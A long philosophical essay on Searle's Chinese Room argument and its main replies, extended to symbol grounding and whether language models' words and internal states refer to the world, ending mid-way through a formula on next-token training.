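On most theories of content, a machine's states can be about something if the machine has the right causes, history or organisation. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the Berkeley philosopher John Searle argued that no computer understands anything just because it runs the right program, however well it behaves.

Searle argued against what he called "strong AI", the view that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind and that its program explains how human minds work. He did not object to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

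### The restaurant stories and the room

Searle took his example from Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, who had written programs to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. People say he didn't eat the hamburger, although that isn't stated in the story. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they contained a "script", a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants. Enthusiasts said such a program understood the story. Searle chose Schank's work because he knew it best, and he said the same argument applied to any other program.

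Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines that he is locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. People outside pass him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. Then they pass him a third batch, with more rules that tell him which symbols to hand back. The rules identify every symbol by its shape alone. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a "script", the second a "story" and the third "questions". They also call the symbols he hands back "answers" and the English rules the "program".

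After a while the rules are so good, and Searle follows them so well, that his answers look exactly like a native speaker's. The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. To them, his answers in both languages are equally good, but he understands only the English stories. Since he has done everything the computer does, he concludes that the computer doesn't understand the Chinese stories either.

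Searle accepted that understanding comes in degrees. He understood French less well than English, and German less well than French. But he put the computer's understanding at zero. In a footnote he added that understanding also requires one's mental states to be true or successful, but that he was asking only whether the computer has mental states at all. His argument therefore bears on accuracy only indirectly. If it works, a machine's program can't give it states of its own that could be accurate or inaccurate.

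### A narrow argument and a wider one

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the narrow argument roughly like this:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

The thought experiment supports premise 2. Strong AI needs only one program that works, so premise 2 has to hold for every program anyone could write, including ones far better than Schank's.

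In 1984 Searle published a wider argument, which doesn't mention the room:

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic. They specify what to do with symbols according to their shapes.
2. Human minds have contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself neither amounts to semantics nor is enough to produce it.
4. Therefore programs by themselves neither amount to minds nor are enough to produce them.

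Here the thought experiment supports premise 3, since Searle has all the syntax and still doesn't know what the symbols mean. He sometimes wrote as if the premise needed no support. *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (Searle 1990) describes it as true by definition "at one level" and as a logical truth. In that case the room would only illustrate the premise, and critics who reject it would be confused about the words, though few of them think they are.

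Neither argument is meant to show that machines can't think. Searle regarded brains as machines that think, and he left open whether people could build another thinking machine, perhaps out of silicon. He denied only that running a program would make it think.

### Someone other than the operator

The systems reply accepts that Searle doesn't understand Chinese but holds that the whole system does. Searle is only one part of that system, like the central processor of a computer. The system also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols. If so, Premise 2 of the narrow argument is true of Searle but irrelevant, because he isn't the system that runs the program.

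Searle answered by imagining that he memorises the rulebook and all the symbols, does every calculation in his head and works outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, but he still wouldn't know what the Chinese word for hamburger means. So, he argued, the system wouldn't understand Chinese either.

This assumes that if some part of Searle understood Chinese, Searle would too. Jack Copeland objected that modules in our brains solve tensor equations when we catch a cricket ball, though few of us could solve one if asked. Alan Turing's "paper machine" of 1948, a chess program in plain English for a person to carry out by hand, suggests something similar. Someone who had never heard of chess could memorise it and produce strings such as "N-KB3". An opponent would face real chess moves, but the person would sincerely deny knowing the game.

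Searle considered the idea that the man who memorises the rules contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. He thought they were not remotely alike, because the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". But this is how the Chinese subsystem looks to the English speaker, and the two sides disagree about what it knows. Searle had a better point when he asked why anyone would credit it with understanding. The only reason seems to be that its answers are good, and the original question was whether good answers are enough. On this point, Searle's accusation that his opponents assumed what they had to prove seems fair, and so does the same accusation against him.

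The virtual mind reply changes premise 1 instead. A supporter of strong AI need only say that running the program creates a mind that understands Chinese, not that the system running it does. A games console can run two characters, one clever and one stupid, without being either. Marvin Minsky suggested a reply of this kind in 1980, and David Cole later worked it out in detail.

Cole noticed that Searle says little about the conversation itself. Schank's programs answered a few questions about other people in restaurants, but a program that could pass for a Chinese speaker would have to answer questions like "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" Its answers wouldn't give Searle's height or his breakfast, and his memories and opinions would play no part in producing them. One program might answer in Chinese as one person and in Korean as another, each denying knowledge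 of the other's language. So if anyone in the room understands Chinese, it isn't Searle, and we should expect him not to understand it whether or not someone else does.

This seriously weakens the narrow argument, but it doesn't show that anyone in the room understands Chinese, because Cole's conclusion is conditional. A character in a novel also has different traits from the author, and nobody thinks the character understands anything. The physicist Roger Penrose found it very implausible that a person's calculations could produce some disembodied understanding that didn't affect the person's own consciousness. But Tim Maudlin thought Searle had not adequately answered the reply.

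### What the operator can and can't tell

Searle gets from his own experience to his conclusion in two steps. He first infers that he understands nothing because it seems to him that he understands nothing. He then infers that nothing in the room understands. The systems and virtual mind replies are objections to the second step, while the philosopher Larry Hauser objects to the first.

Hauser accused Searle of a bias that goes back to Descartes. Descartes could clearly imagine himself existing without his body, and wrongly concluded that he could exist without it. Searle likewise assumes that how things seem to him from the inside is how they are. People who understand a language normally know that they do, but the man in the room is not a normal case. Perhaps he understands Chinese without the usual awareness that he does.

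Searle has evidence beyond introspection that he doesn't understand Chinese. He can't say in English what the Chinese story was about, or pick out the Chinese word for a hamburger put in front of him. A person who understood Chinese without realising it would presumably show some sign of it in tests like these.

A defender of Hauser could answer that the tests reach only the English-speaking side of Searle, and that he answers every question about hamburgers correctly when it is asked in Chinese. Roger Sperry's split-brain experiments offer some precedent for such a division, since they suggest that one brain may support two centres of consciousness that both understand some language, although only one controls speech. But this defence places the understanding in a part of Searle that is cut off from the English speaker, which is close to the systems reply. Hauser is right that Searle's sense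 that he doesn't understand Chinese proves nothing by itself, but he gives little reason to think it is mistaken.

According to the other minds reply, our only evidence that other people understand Chinese is their behaviour, so if a computer behaves as well as they do, we should say that it understands too. Searle thought that this deserved only a short answer. The question, he wrote, is what we attribute to people when we say that they understand, not how we know that they understand. The room is supposed to show that understanding can't be just computation with the right output.

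This answer works if the room has already shown that. For anyone still undecided, the reply shows that if a system without understanding could match a person's behaviour in every situation, natural selection couldn't have favoured understanding, because predators, mates and rivals would have responded the same way to both kinds of creature. Searle could say that understanding is simply how biological brains happen to produce the behaviour. Understanding would then be a by-product of evolution, which is possible but odd for something that seems so useful.

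### Water pipes and Leibniz's mill

Some critics gave up on Schank's programs and instead proposed one that would simulate each neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain while she reads a story and answers questions about it. They argued that if the simulation doesn't understand Chinese, then she doesn't either.

Searle first remarked that this was a strange proposal for a believer in strong AI to make, because the attraction of strong AI was that one could explain the mind without studying the brain. He then changed the room so that the man operates an enormous set of water pipes and valves, arranged like the neurons in the speaker's brain. When Chinese symbols come in, the man looks up which taps to turn, and eventually an answer comes out. The man doesn't understand Chinese, and Searle argued that the pipes don't either.

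The support for premise 2 is different here. In the original room, Searle reported on his own lack of understanding. Now the man only turns taps, and we have to rely on our sense that plumbing doesn't understand anything. Gottfried Leibniz relied on a similar intuition in his *Monadology*, about three centuries ago. He imagined a machine that could think and perceive, enlarged until a person could walk into it as they would a mill. The visitor would find parts pushing one another and nothing that explained a perception. Leibniz concluded that we should not look for perception in a machine.

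Searle can't go as far as Leibniz, because he is certain that brains think, even though a visitor to an enlarged brain would see, at best, squirts of neurotransmitter. He therefore needs a reason to trust the intuition about pipes but not the same intuition about neurons. His reason is that a brain has causal powers that produce understanding, whereas the pipes copy only the pattern of its firings. But he doesn't say what those powers are, and a visitor to the enlarged brain wouldn't see them.

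Other thought experiments support the opposite intuition. Cole imagined that each of his neurons was conscious and knew only its own job. The neurons would find it absurd that together they understood English, but they would be wrong. Other philosophers have imagined replacing a person's neurons one at a time with devices that do the same job, while the person keeps talking as before. Searle's view seems to imply that at some stage the words stop meaning anything to the speaker, but it is hard to say when, or whether the speaker would notice.

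Searle also accused his opponents of confusing simulation with duplication. A computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't leave anyone drenched, and he saw no more reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand. This is a fair warning, but it doesn't settle whether a computer could understand, since some things can be duplicated in other materials. An artificial heart, for example, isn't biological but still pumps blood. David Chalmers suggested that a simulation of something is the real thing if being that thing depends only on how its parts are organised, and not on what they are made of. Searle compares understanding to lactation, which depends on particular chemistry, while his critics think it is more like pumping blood.

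### Whether syntax could be enough

Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, objected to premise 3 of the wider argument. They agreed with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese. They also doubted that programs of Schank's kind would ever lead to a thinking machine, because such programs had performed badly at things that brains do easily. But they thought that Searle had no right to claim to know premise 3, which already does most of the work of his conclusion. They made their point with a parallel argument:

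1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. The essential property of light is luminance.
3. Forces by themselves neither amount to luminance nor are enough to produce it.
4. Therefore electricity and magnetism neither amount to light nor are enough to produce it.

Suppose someone had put this argument to James Clerk Maxwell soon after 1864, when he proposed that light consists of electromagnetic waves. To support premise 3, the critic shakes a bar magnet in a dark room. By Maxwell's theory this produces electromagnetic waves, but the room stays dark. The magnet moves too slowly, by a factor of about 10¹⁵, to produce waves that anyone could see, so the darkness reflects the limits of human eyesight and isn't evidence against the theory. Searle's room may likewise seem to contain no meaning because people know so little about how meaning arises.

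Searle replied that the two cases aren't alike. Electromagnetic waves have physical effects that scientists can investigate. Symbols, considered just as symbols, have no power except to bring about the next step of the program, so scientists have nothing further to discover. He also imagined getting bored in the room and treating the Chinese symbols as moves in a chess game, while someone at the window reads them as predictions about the stock market. Nothing in the symbols makes one interpretation right and the others wrong.

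This argument supports premise 3 better than the room does, because it doesn't depend on what the operator feels or knows. It resembles Newman's objection to Russell about matching structures. As with Dennett's thermostat, though, the more a system does, the fewer interpretations fit it, and a long conversation about hamburgers would probably make little sense if read as a game of chess. Ruling out the other interpretations altogether would probably require looking at how the symbols are connected to things outside the room, which is the idea behind the robot reply and the literature on symbol grounding.

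A recent attack on premise 3 looks inside the rulebook. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, points out that the people outside could ask for the product of any two numbers. There are infinitely many such questions, and a finite book can't list all the answers. The book must therefore contain a method of multiplication that works for cases nobody wrote down. Choi measures this ability with a ratio:

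I(S) = log N(S) / C(S)

Here N is the number of independent outputs the system S can produce, and C is the length in bits of S's complete description. A table of the 100 products of single digits takes about 700 bits, so its score is about 0.01, and adding more entries lowers the score. A general method of multiplication stays the same length as the numbers get longer, so its score grows without limit. Choi says that a system with this property knows its subject and doesn't just memorise it. He claims this refutes premise 3 for any subject whose correct answers can be specified.

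Choi is right that the rulebook must generalise, which corrects a common picture of the room as a giant phrasebook. But Searle could accept this, because he allowed the rulebook to contain any program and never denied that syntax can produce correct answers. He said that a computer that prints "4" in answer to "2 plus 2" has no idea that "4" means 4, and Choi's definition of knowing does not require that understanding.

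### Programs and running computers

Critics have also argued that premise 1 of the wider argument, although true, is about the wrong thing. A program is an abstract set of instructions. A computer running one is a physical object full of voltages that cause other voltages. As Dennett remarked, a program lying on a shelf can't even add. Chalmers parodied Searle's reasoning, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, with an argument about baking:

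1. Recipes are syntactic.
2. Syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness.
3. Cakes are crumbly.
4. Therefore following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake.

The premises seem as good as Searle's, but the conclusion is silly. The written recipe isn't crumbly, but a cook who follows it carries out a physical process that makes a crumbly cake.

Searle anticipated this kind of objection and tried to answer it with a dilemma. Supporters of strong AI must attribute the causal powers either to the bare symbols or to the hardware. He argued that the bare symbols have no causal powers of the relevant kind. The hardware does have causal powers, since his own computers gave off heat and hummed, and he saw no logical reason why they couldn't also give off consciousness. But supporters of strong AI can't appeal to the physics of silicon, because they hold that the hardware doesn't matter.

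The dilemma leaves out a third possibility. Chips, water pipes and a man with a rulebook have different physics, but when they run the same program they share a causal pattern. Each state causes the next, and a different input would have caused something else. A supporter of strong AI can say that this pattern, which is neither a mere symbol nor specific to silicon, produces understanding.

In the 1990s Searle argued that science can't discover computation in a physical system, because computation exists only relative to an observer. He said that the molecules in a wall move in so many ways that some part of their movement must match the steps of WordStar, an early word processor. Chalmers, Ned Block and John Haugeland replied that a match isn't enough, because a computer running WordStar would have put a different letter on the screen if someone had pressed a different key, and nothing like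 this is true of the wall. Their reply seems convincing. It also weakens Searle's earlier objection to the systems reply, which was that it would oblige us to say that stomachs understand things because we can describe digestion as information processing.

The baking parody also has a weakness. A cake recipe works only with the right ingredients, so following it with sand doesn't produce a cake, which is Searle's point about brains. The parody shows that "running a program isn't enough" doesn't follow from "programs are syntactic" alone, but it doesn't show that any ingredients will do.

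### Understanding, intentionality and consciousness

Searle and his readers have drawn at least three conclusions from the room, and the support for them is uneven.

Searle's original conclusion was about understanding in the everyday sense, such as knowing what the word "hamburger" means. The thought experiment gives good reason to think that whoever or whatever carries out a program need not understand what the program is about. This refutes strong AI if strong AI says that the processor, or the person doing its job, must come to understand Chinese. It doesn't refute the claim that running the program produces understanding somewhere else. Schank was unclear about whether the computer or the program understands. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he credited the computer with understanding in the title of a 1978 paper and the program in the text.

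Many more philosophers accept that a program alone doesn't determine what a machine's states are about. Fodor said in 1980 that Searle was certainly right about this, though he thought suitable causal connections to the world would supply what was missing. The theories of Dretske, Millikan and Shea lead to the same conclusion, because they make content depend partly on history. None of these philosophers needs the Chinese Room argument to reach it. On their theories, R can be about solid objects even if nothing in the delivery robot could recognise that it is.

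Some early critics of Searle pointed out that the symbols in the room already have meanings, since they are Chinese. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, Searle replied that the symbols have only derived intentionality, which comes from Chinese speakers, and that he was asking about intrinsic intentionality. He also held that intrinsically intentional states must be at least potentially conscious. Someone who rejects that link between intentionality and consciousness, as Dretske seems to in his account of belief, can accept that programs alone don't determine content and still hold that a computer could have intentionality of its own.

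By 2010 Searle was saying he had shown decades earlier that running a program isn't sufficient for consciousness. The room supports this claim the least of the three. The operator is conscious and can report that he doesn't consciously understand Chinese, but if running the program produced a second consciousness, he would have no way of noticing it. That leaves the feeling that rulebooks and water pipes couldn't be conscious, and a similar feeling about the brain misleads us. Dennett thinks Searle always confused the claim that one can't get meaning from syntax with the claim that one can't get consciousness of meaning from syntax.

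### Language models in the room

When Searle wrote, no program could hold the conversation he imagined. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), notes that language models can now pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, and that this makes the debate less hypothetical.

In an updated version of the room, the rulebook contains billions of numbers set by a training process. The operator turns each Chinese symbol into a list of numbers, multiplies and adds for perhaps thousands of years, and looks up which symbol to hand back. He would learn no more about hamburgers from this than he did from Schank's rules.

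Searle and the Churchlands had already argued about neural networks in 1990. The Churchlands said that a network transforms patterns of activity and doesn't apply rules to symbols, so the Chinese Room argument doesn't count against it. Searle replied that a machine working step by step can do any calculation that a network does in parallel, and so can a man in a room. He also imagined a "Chinese gym" full of English speakers who play the parts of the network's units. None of them understands Chinese, and Searle said that the gym as a whole has no way to learn what the words mean. A Soviet story from 1961 had a similar plot, in which 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium pass numbers to one another and find out the next day that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese.

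Churchland and Churchland answered that no neuron in a brain understands English either. They calculated that a gym faithful to the brain would need at least 10¹⁴ people, more than the population of 10,000 earths, but thought that if anyone could assemble it, we should expect it to think. Copeland also found a mistake in Searle's logic. Searle rightly warns that a simulation can lack properties of the thing it simulates, so we can't conclude that a network doesn't understand Chinese just because a man simulating it doesn't.

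These answers work better for brains, and perhaps for machines with brain-like hardware, than for language models. A language model is a program that runs on ordinary digital chips, so the man who does its arithmetic by hand is running the same program, not simulating something else. If Searle's argument works against any program, it works against a language model. His critics can still reply, as they did about Schank's programs, that we can't infer from the man's ignorance whether running the program produces understanding.

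Some researchers think the way forward is to study what is inside the models. Van Duijn and colleagues attribute this view to Ellie Pavlick, and also report two views about how text might supply meaning. The evidence they review is mixed. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, and 13% when it was an unlikely one. Newer models that reason in steps do much better, but the likelihood of the answer still affects them. Mancoridis and colleagues found in 2025 that models could correctly define an ABAB rhyme scheme and then fail to use one.

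Results like these show how robust a model's abilities are. They can't settle the dispute with Searle, because he assumed that the answers were perfect. If a future model made no such mistakes, his argument would be as strong as before. Asking a chatbot whether it understands doesn't help much either, since it may say that it does and, a few questions later, agree with Searle that it doesn't.

In a 2022 survey, researchers in language processing split about evenly on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Van Duijn and colleagues still describe the field as deeply divided, and they think the philosophical dispute is partly about words. That seems right, but people have reasons for their choice of words. Some use "understanding" to explain and predict what a system can do, and for them an understanding that made no difference to behaviour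 would add nothing. Searle uses the word for what he has in English and lacks in Chinese. If researchers found a state in a language model that carried information about hamburgers and guided everything the model wrote about them, Shea might well count it as a representation, but Searle would call it one more formal symbol.

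## Whether sensors or text can give a machine's symbols meaning

In Searle's original Chinese room, symbols are connected only to other symbols. Many of his critics accepted that a computer in that position couldn't know what a hamburger is, but suggested that a computer with cameras, microphones, wheels and arms could learn what "hamburger" means as a child does, by seeing hamburgers, handling them and hearing people name them. This argument is called the robot reply.

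Searle answered by adding a ticker tape to the room. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the operator receives digits on the tape as well as Chinese characters, and a longer rulebook tells him what to do with both. The digits come from a video camera, but he doesn't know that. Searle concluded that sensors give the operator more work without helping him work out what the characters mean.

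The tape is a fair analogy for the delivery robot, whose processor receives brightness values with no label showing that they came from a pavement. But the operator's ignorance shows that the robot's states lack content only if a state's content has to be recognisable to whatever processes it. The theories on which R has content don't require this. If they did, they would have trouble explaining how brain states have content, since a neuron in the visual cortex also receives only signals from other cells.

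Fodor thought Searle had made a simpler mistake. He argued that a robot might have beliefs about hamburgers if the right causal links connected its states to hamburgers. A man sitting in the robot's head and reading a tape is the wrong kind of link, but that doesn't show that every link would fail. Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right links were. He also left it unclear why the man is the wrong kind of link if he passes on exactly the signals that a chip would.

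Putting a man inside the robot may not defeat the robot reply. Cole's argument about whose answers come out of the room also applies to the robot. Asked in Chinese what it sees, the robot might answer "I see you!", while Searle, phoned inside it and asked the same question in English, would complain about seeing the same four walls. The philosopher Georges Rey similarly combined the robot and systems replies. By 1991 Fodor had given up his earlier version of the robot reply. He now denied that a room with a man in it runs the program at all, because in a real computer each symbol directly causes the next step. Searle called this perhaps the most desperate criticism he had received.

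### A dictionary with no way out

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad restated the problem without relying on what an operator understands. He imagined a system that knows no language and has to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each string of characters it looks up leads only to more characters, never to anything they stand for. The symbol grounding problem is the problem of explaining how a system's symbols could have meaning without a person to interpret them.

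Harnad raised the symbol grounding problem for programs that follow hand-written rules for symbols, and he thought it could be solved. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, explain that he wanted to connect symbols to two other kinds of internal state. Iconic representations preserve something of the shapes that objects project onto the senses. Categorical representations pick out the features that members of a category share, so that the system can recognise new members. Harnad expected neural networks to supply both. The symbol "hamburger" would then connect to the states a robot uses to tell hamburgers from other things.

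Coelho Mollo and Millière object that these connections run from one internal state to another. Suppose engineers attach the symbol "child" to R, so that the delivery robot prints the word whenever R exceeds its threshold. If the word gets its meaning from R, it can only mean what R means, and R might be about a child, a solid object or a shape in the camera image. The camera connects the symbol to light from the street, but that doesn't settle which of these R is about.

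Harnad later argued that even a robot with grounded symbols would lack the feeling of understanding. That feeling is a further requirement, and a symbol could presumably be about hamburgers without it.

### Words with a history

A language model trained only on text seems able to connect words only to other words. In 2020 the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Alexander Koller compared such a model to a clever octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable between two islands. The octopus learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. It has never come across a coconut on land, and nothing in the signals connects the word "coconut" to coconuts. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn what it means.

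Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reply that these models' training text is more than bare form because it has a history. They compare two ways of coming across the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Ants wandering through sand could leave a trail that happens to look like it, or Luke, a student who has just read the sentence in a very short article, could send it in a text message. Only Luke has said anything about Giuseppe Peano, and what he said is false, because Kurt Gödel proved the result.

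Luke's only substantial belief about Peano is false, and it describes Gödel. His word "Peano" still seems to refer to Peano, because it comes from a community whose use of the name goes back to the man himself. If a name referred to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs, Luke would be talking about Gödel and his message would be true. Similarly, the word "beech" refers to beeches even when the speaker can't tell them from elms, so a speaker who points at an elm and says "That's a beech" is wrong.

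Philosophers call this view externalism. Hilary Putnam's best-known illustration is Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the stuff in its rivers has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anybody knew any chemistry, people on the two planets would have had the same beliefs about what they called "water". Yet the word referred to H₂O here and to XYZ there, because those were the liquids that the two communities had been using it for. (Putnam later used similar reasoning to argue that a brain in a vat couldn't refer to brains or vats.)

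If a language model reads the same article as Luke and produces the same sentence, the history of its word "Peano" also goes back to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that lack of contact with the world doesn't prevent a model's words from referring. In their view, reference depends on whether the model belongs to the community that uses the word. They leave that open, though they think the usual reasons for saying no are weak. They also imagine Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through a text screen. Most people would say that his words refer to things outside. But people may count Izzy as a speaker because he is human, not because of how he uses the screen.

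A machine's words might also refer to things even if the machine itself doesn't. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, point out that "Shakespeare" on a photocopied page refers to Shakespeare, even if the page blew into a faulty copier. New sentences can inherit meaning too. They imagine a program that swaps the names in sentences. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". That sentence is meaningful and false, even if nobody has written it before, but the program has no beliefs about Obama. So a chatbot's false sentence doesn't show that any state inside the chatbot misrepresents the world.

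Lederman and Mahowald argue that not every word a language model uses can inherit its meaning from earlier use, because models can apparently invent a name for something new and keep using it. They suggest that this ability is some evidence that the models have beliefs and intentions, at least for people who share Dennett's view of belief.

### Five kinds of grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask about a model's internal states as well as its words. A language model calculates with vectors, which are lists of numbers, and a vector seems no better connected to the world than a Chinese character. They think the debate has suffered because researchers use "grounding" for at least five things:

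- **Referential grounding** connects a representation to the thing in the world that it is about.
- **Sensorimotor grounding** connects a word to sensory and motor states, for example "football" to the states involved in seeing and kicking one.
- **Relational grounding** connects a word to other words, such as "bachelor" to "unmarried".
- **Communicative grounding** is the work that people in a conversation do to make sure they have understood each other.
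- **Epistemic grounding** connects words to stored information, such as a database of medical facts.

Only referential grounding connects symbols to the world, because other kinds of grounding connect representations to more representations. Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate this with an imaginary brain implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does. A network trained on recordings from millions of people learns to predict the next few seconds of a recording. It would link the word "football" to many sights, sounds and movements, but like a language model, it would have learned only from records of other people's interactions with the world.

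For referential grounding, they combine two requirements from Dretske: a state must have an informational link to the thing it refers to, and a history that gives it a function. They think text can provide the informational link. Hardly anyone has been near enriched uranium, but people can think about it because they have heard or read about it from others, and a language model could be connected to it in the same way, through what people have written.

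The second requirement is harder to meet. A model's basic training rewards it for predicting the next token, and it can succeed or fail at that whatever the facts are. Developers then often add reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers, usually partly for truthfulness, and training adjusts the model to produce answers they would rank highly. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this gives the model a function that depends on the world, so it misrepresents the world when it states a falsehood. They suggest more tentatively that instructions and examples in a prompt could briefly give it such a function.

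On this account, a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. A text-only model can be grounded through feedback. CLIP, a network that learns to match photographs with their captions, receives images but has no obvious function of representing the world correctly. In SayCan, a language model breaks down a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot. The robot's successes and failures never alter the model, so Coelho Mollo and Millière think the body does nothing to ground the model. A body can help when it is part of the training. In a 2020 experiment by Hill and colleagues, an agent in a virtual room learned that an unfamiliar object was called "a dax" and earned rewards for picking it up when told to.

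The appeal to feedback has a weakness, because people reward answers they believe. If all the raters shared a mistake, training would reinforce it. One could therefore say that the model's function is to produce what the raters will accept. This is the same problem Fodor raised about the frog, except that the choice is between truth and acceptance rather than between flies and small, dark, moving things. The standard answer also works here when raters can look things up, since they then accept an answer partly because it is true. It is much less convincing for questions they can't check.

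### Warsaw or Kraków

Some researchers hoped to avoid the question of causal links by pointing to similarities between the structure of a model's activity and the structure of the world. In several language models, names of similar colours produce similar activity, and in others the activity for different cities reflects where the cities are. As with maps, such a match counts as representation only if the system uses it. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Iwan Williams (2025) adds a difficulty specific to text. Because people write about the world, patterns in their writing partly mirror it, so a model that had captured only those patterns would also match the world as a side effect.

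Williams divides the question of use into two parts, the first being whether the model's processing responds to the internal relation at all. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found some evidence that it does. Certain language models answer questions about capitals by adding a vector that takes them from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector for other countries, it pushed the models from "China" towards "Beijing" and from "Somalia" towards "Mogadishu". This often raised the capital's ranking without making it the answer, and in 37% of cases it had no effect.

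The second question is whether the model succeeds because its internal relations match the world or because they match the text. The answer depends on what counts as success. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków and few people have heard yet. A model that answers "Warsaw" is wrong if its task is to name the capital, but right if its task is to predict what people write. Like Shea, Williams uses the model's training history to decide which task it has. Next-token training favours likely words whether or not the resulting statement is true, while human feedback can favour answers because they are true.

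Even a model trained only to predict the next token might use a map of the real world as an intermediate step. To imitate someone who is bad at geography, it could start from the correct geography and then distort it. Williams proposes an experiment to test this. Australia often appears in text with Sydney, and Nigeria with Lagos, although neither city is the capital. Researchers could adjust a model's internal relations to fit either the real capitals or the cities that appear most often with each country, and see which adjustment improves its performance more.

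Chen and colleagues ran part of this test in 2023. When they shifted a model's internal representation of a city's location away from the real coordinates, the model became worse at naming the city's country. But they didn't compare this with the effect of disturbing patterns in the text. They also scored the answers by whether they were true. Williams thinks they should have scored them by probability, because the models had received no human feedback. He concludes that a text-only model could represent the real world, but that nobody has yet shown that one does.

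### The argument that the outputs mean nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject the whole idea that a model's sentences have literal meaning. Their argument is short:

1. A string of words has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if certain intentions lie behind it.
2. Language models don't have intentions of the right kind.
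3. Therefore their outputs have no literal meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support premise 1 with an example of an ambiguous word. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and naturally assumes she means that. Most people would still judge that she said something false, because she meant the animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye then argue more generally that any string of sounds or letters could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so something has to connect a speaker's use of it to the conventions of one of them.

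The intentions can be implicit. A child can mean something by "bat" without knowing what a convention is. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account, it is enough that the child has a concept that corresponds to the word and says the word because of a thought containing that concept.

They argue for premise 2 from how language models work. Tokens are often fragments without meaning, and "bat" gets the same vector whether the text is about caves or cricket. The same type of network can process protein sequences or brain scans, and the numbers don't show which it is processing. A language model is trained to predict tokens, so if it intends anything, it intends to do that. When someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers facts about trains, whereas a model calculates which tokens are likely to come next.

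On this view, people find the outputs useful because readers supply an "ersatz" meaning by treating the text as if a competent speaker had written it. If a chatbot says that a bat is a mammal that can fly, readers take "bat" to mean the animal because they learn something from the sentence when they read it that way.

Their evidence for premise 2 is weaker than it looks. "Bat" has a single vector only at the first step, and later layers of the network change it according to the surrounding words. A state that occurs when "bat" means the animal but not when it means the cricket bat, and that affects what the model writes next, is fairly close to their own description of an implicit intention. They could answer that this state reflects a pattern in text and isn't a concept of an animal, but the two sides disagree about exactly that, so premise 2 can't settle it.

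Externalists mostly dispute premise 1. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with a point from Saul Kripke, one of the founders of externalism. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark isn't referring to the emperor, because borrowing a name requires intending to use it as other people do. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that reference may require such an intention, but only a very minimal one, of the sort small children have. They think ants obviously lack it and Luke has it, but they call language models a much harder case and warn against holding them to a higher standard than children.

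Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies have meaning, because the copier preserves what an author meant. The producer of a text therefore doesn't always need intentions of its own, but they argue that a language model doesn't preserve enough of other people's. They imagine a community whose language has the same grammar and word patterns as English but completely different meanings. A model trained on that community's writing would end up with the same internal settings as one trained on English, and give the same outputs. This shows that the settings alone don't determine what the words mean. It doesn't rule out that a model's words inherit their reference from the people whose writing it was trained on. As in the Twin Earth thought experiment, speakers can be alike inside and still refer to different things if their words have different histories.

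### What the history leaves out

A word's history doesn't explain how a model keeps track of what it is writing about. "Paris" names both a city in France and a town in Texas, and a model has read about both. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts that language models can inherit reference but argues that they also need an internal organisation to make use of it. This organisation, which Rhee calls a referential profile, includes what a user of the word can infer about the thing, what they distinguish it from, and which corrections they accept. People build such profiles partly from sight and memory, while a text-only model has only the traces that other people's profiles have left in language.

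Rhee describes how training could store these traces. At each step, the model summarises the context in a vector h and gives every possible next token v a score:

z_v = ⟨h, e_v⟩ + b_v

Here e_v is a vector that the model has learned for the token, b_v is a fixed adjustment, and the angle brackets measure how well h and e_v line up. The model converts the scores into probabilities p(v | h). When training reveals the actual next token y, the error L changes with each score as follows:

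∂L/∂z_v = p(v | h) − 1 if v = y, and p(v | h) otherwise

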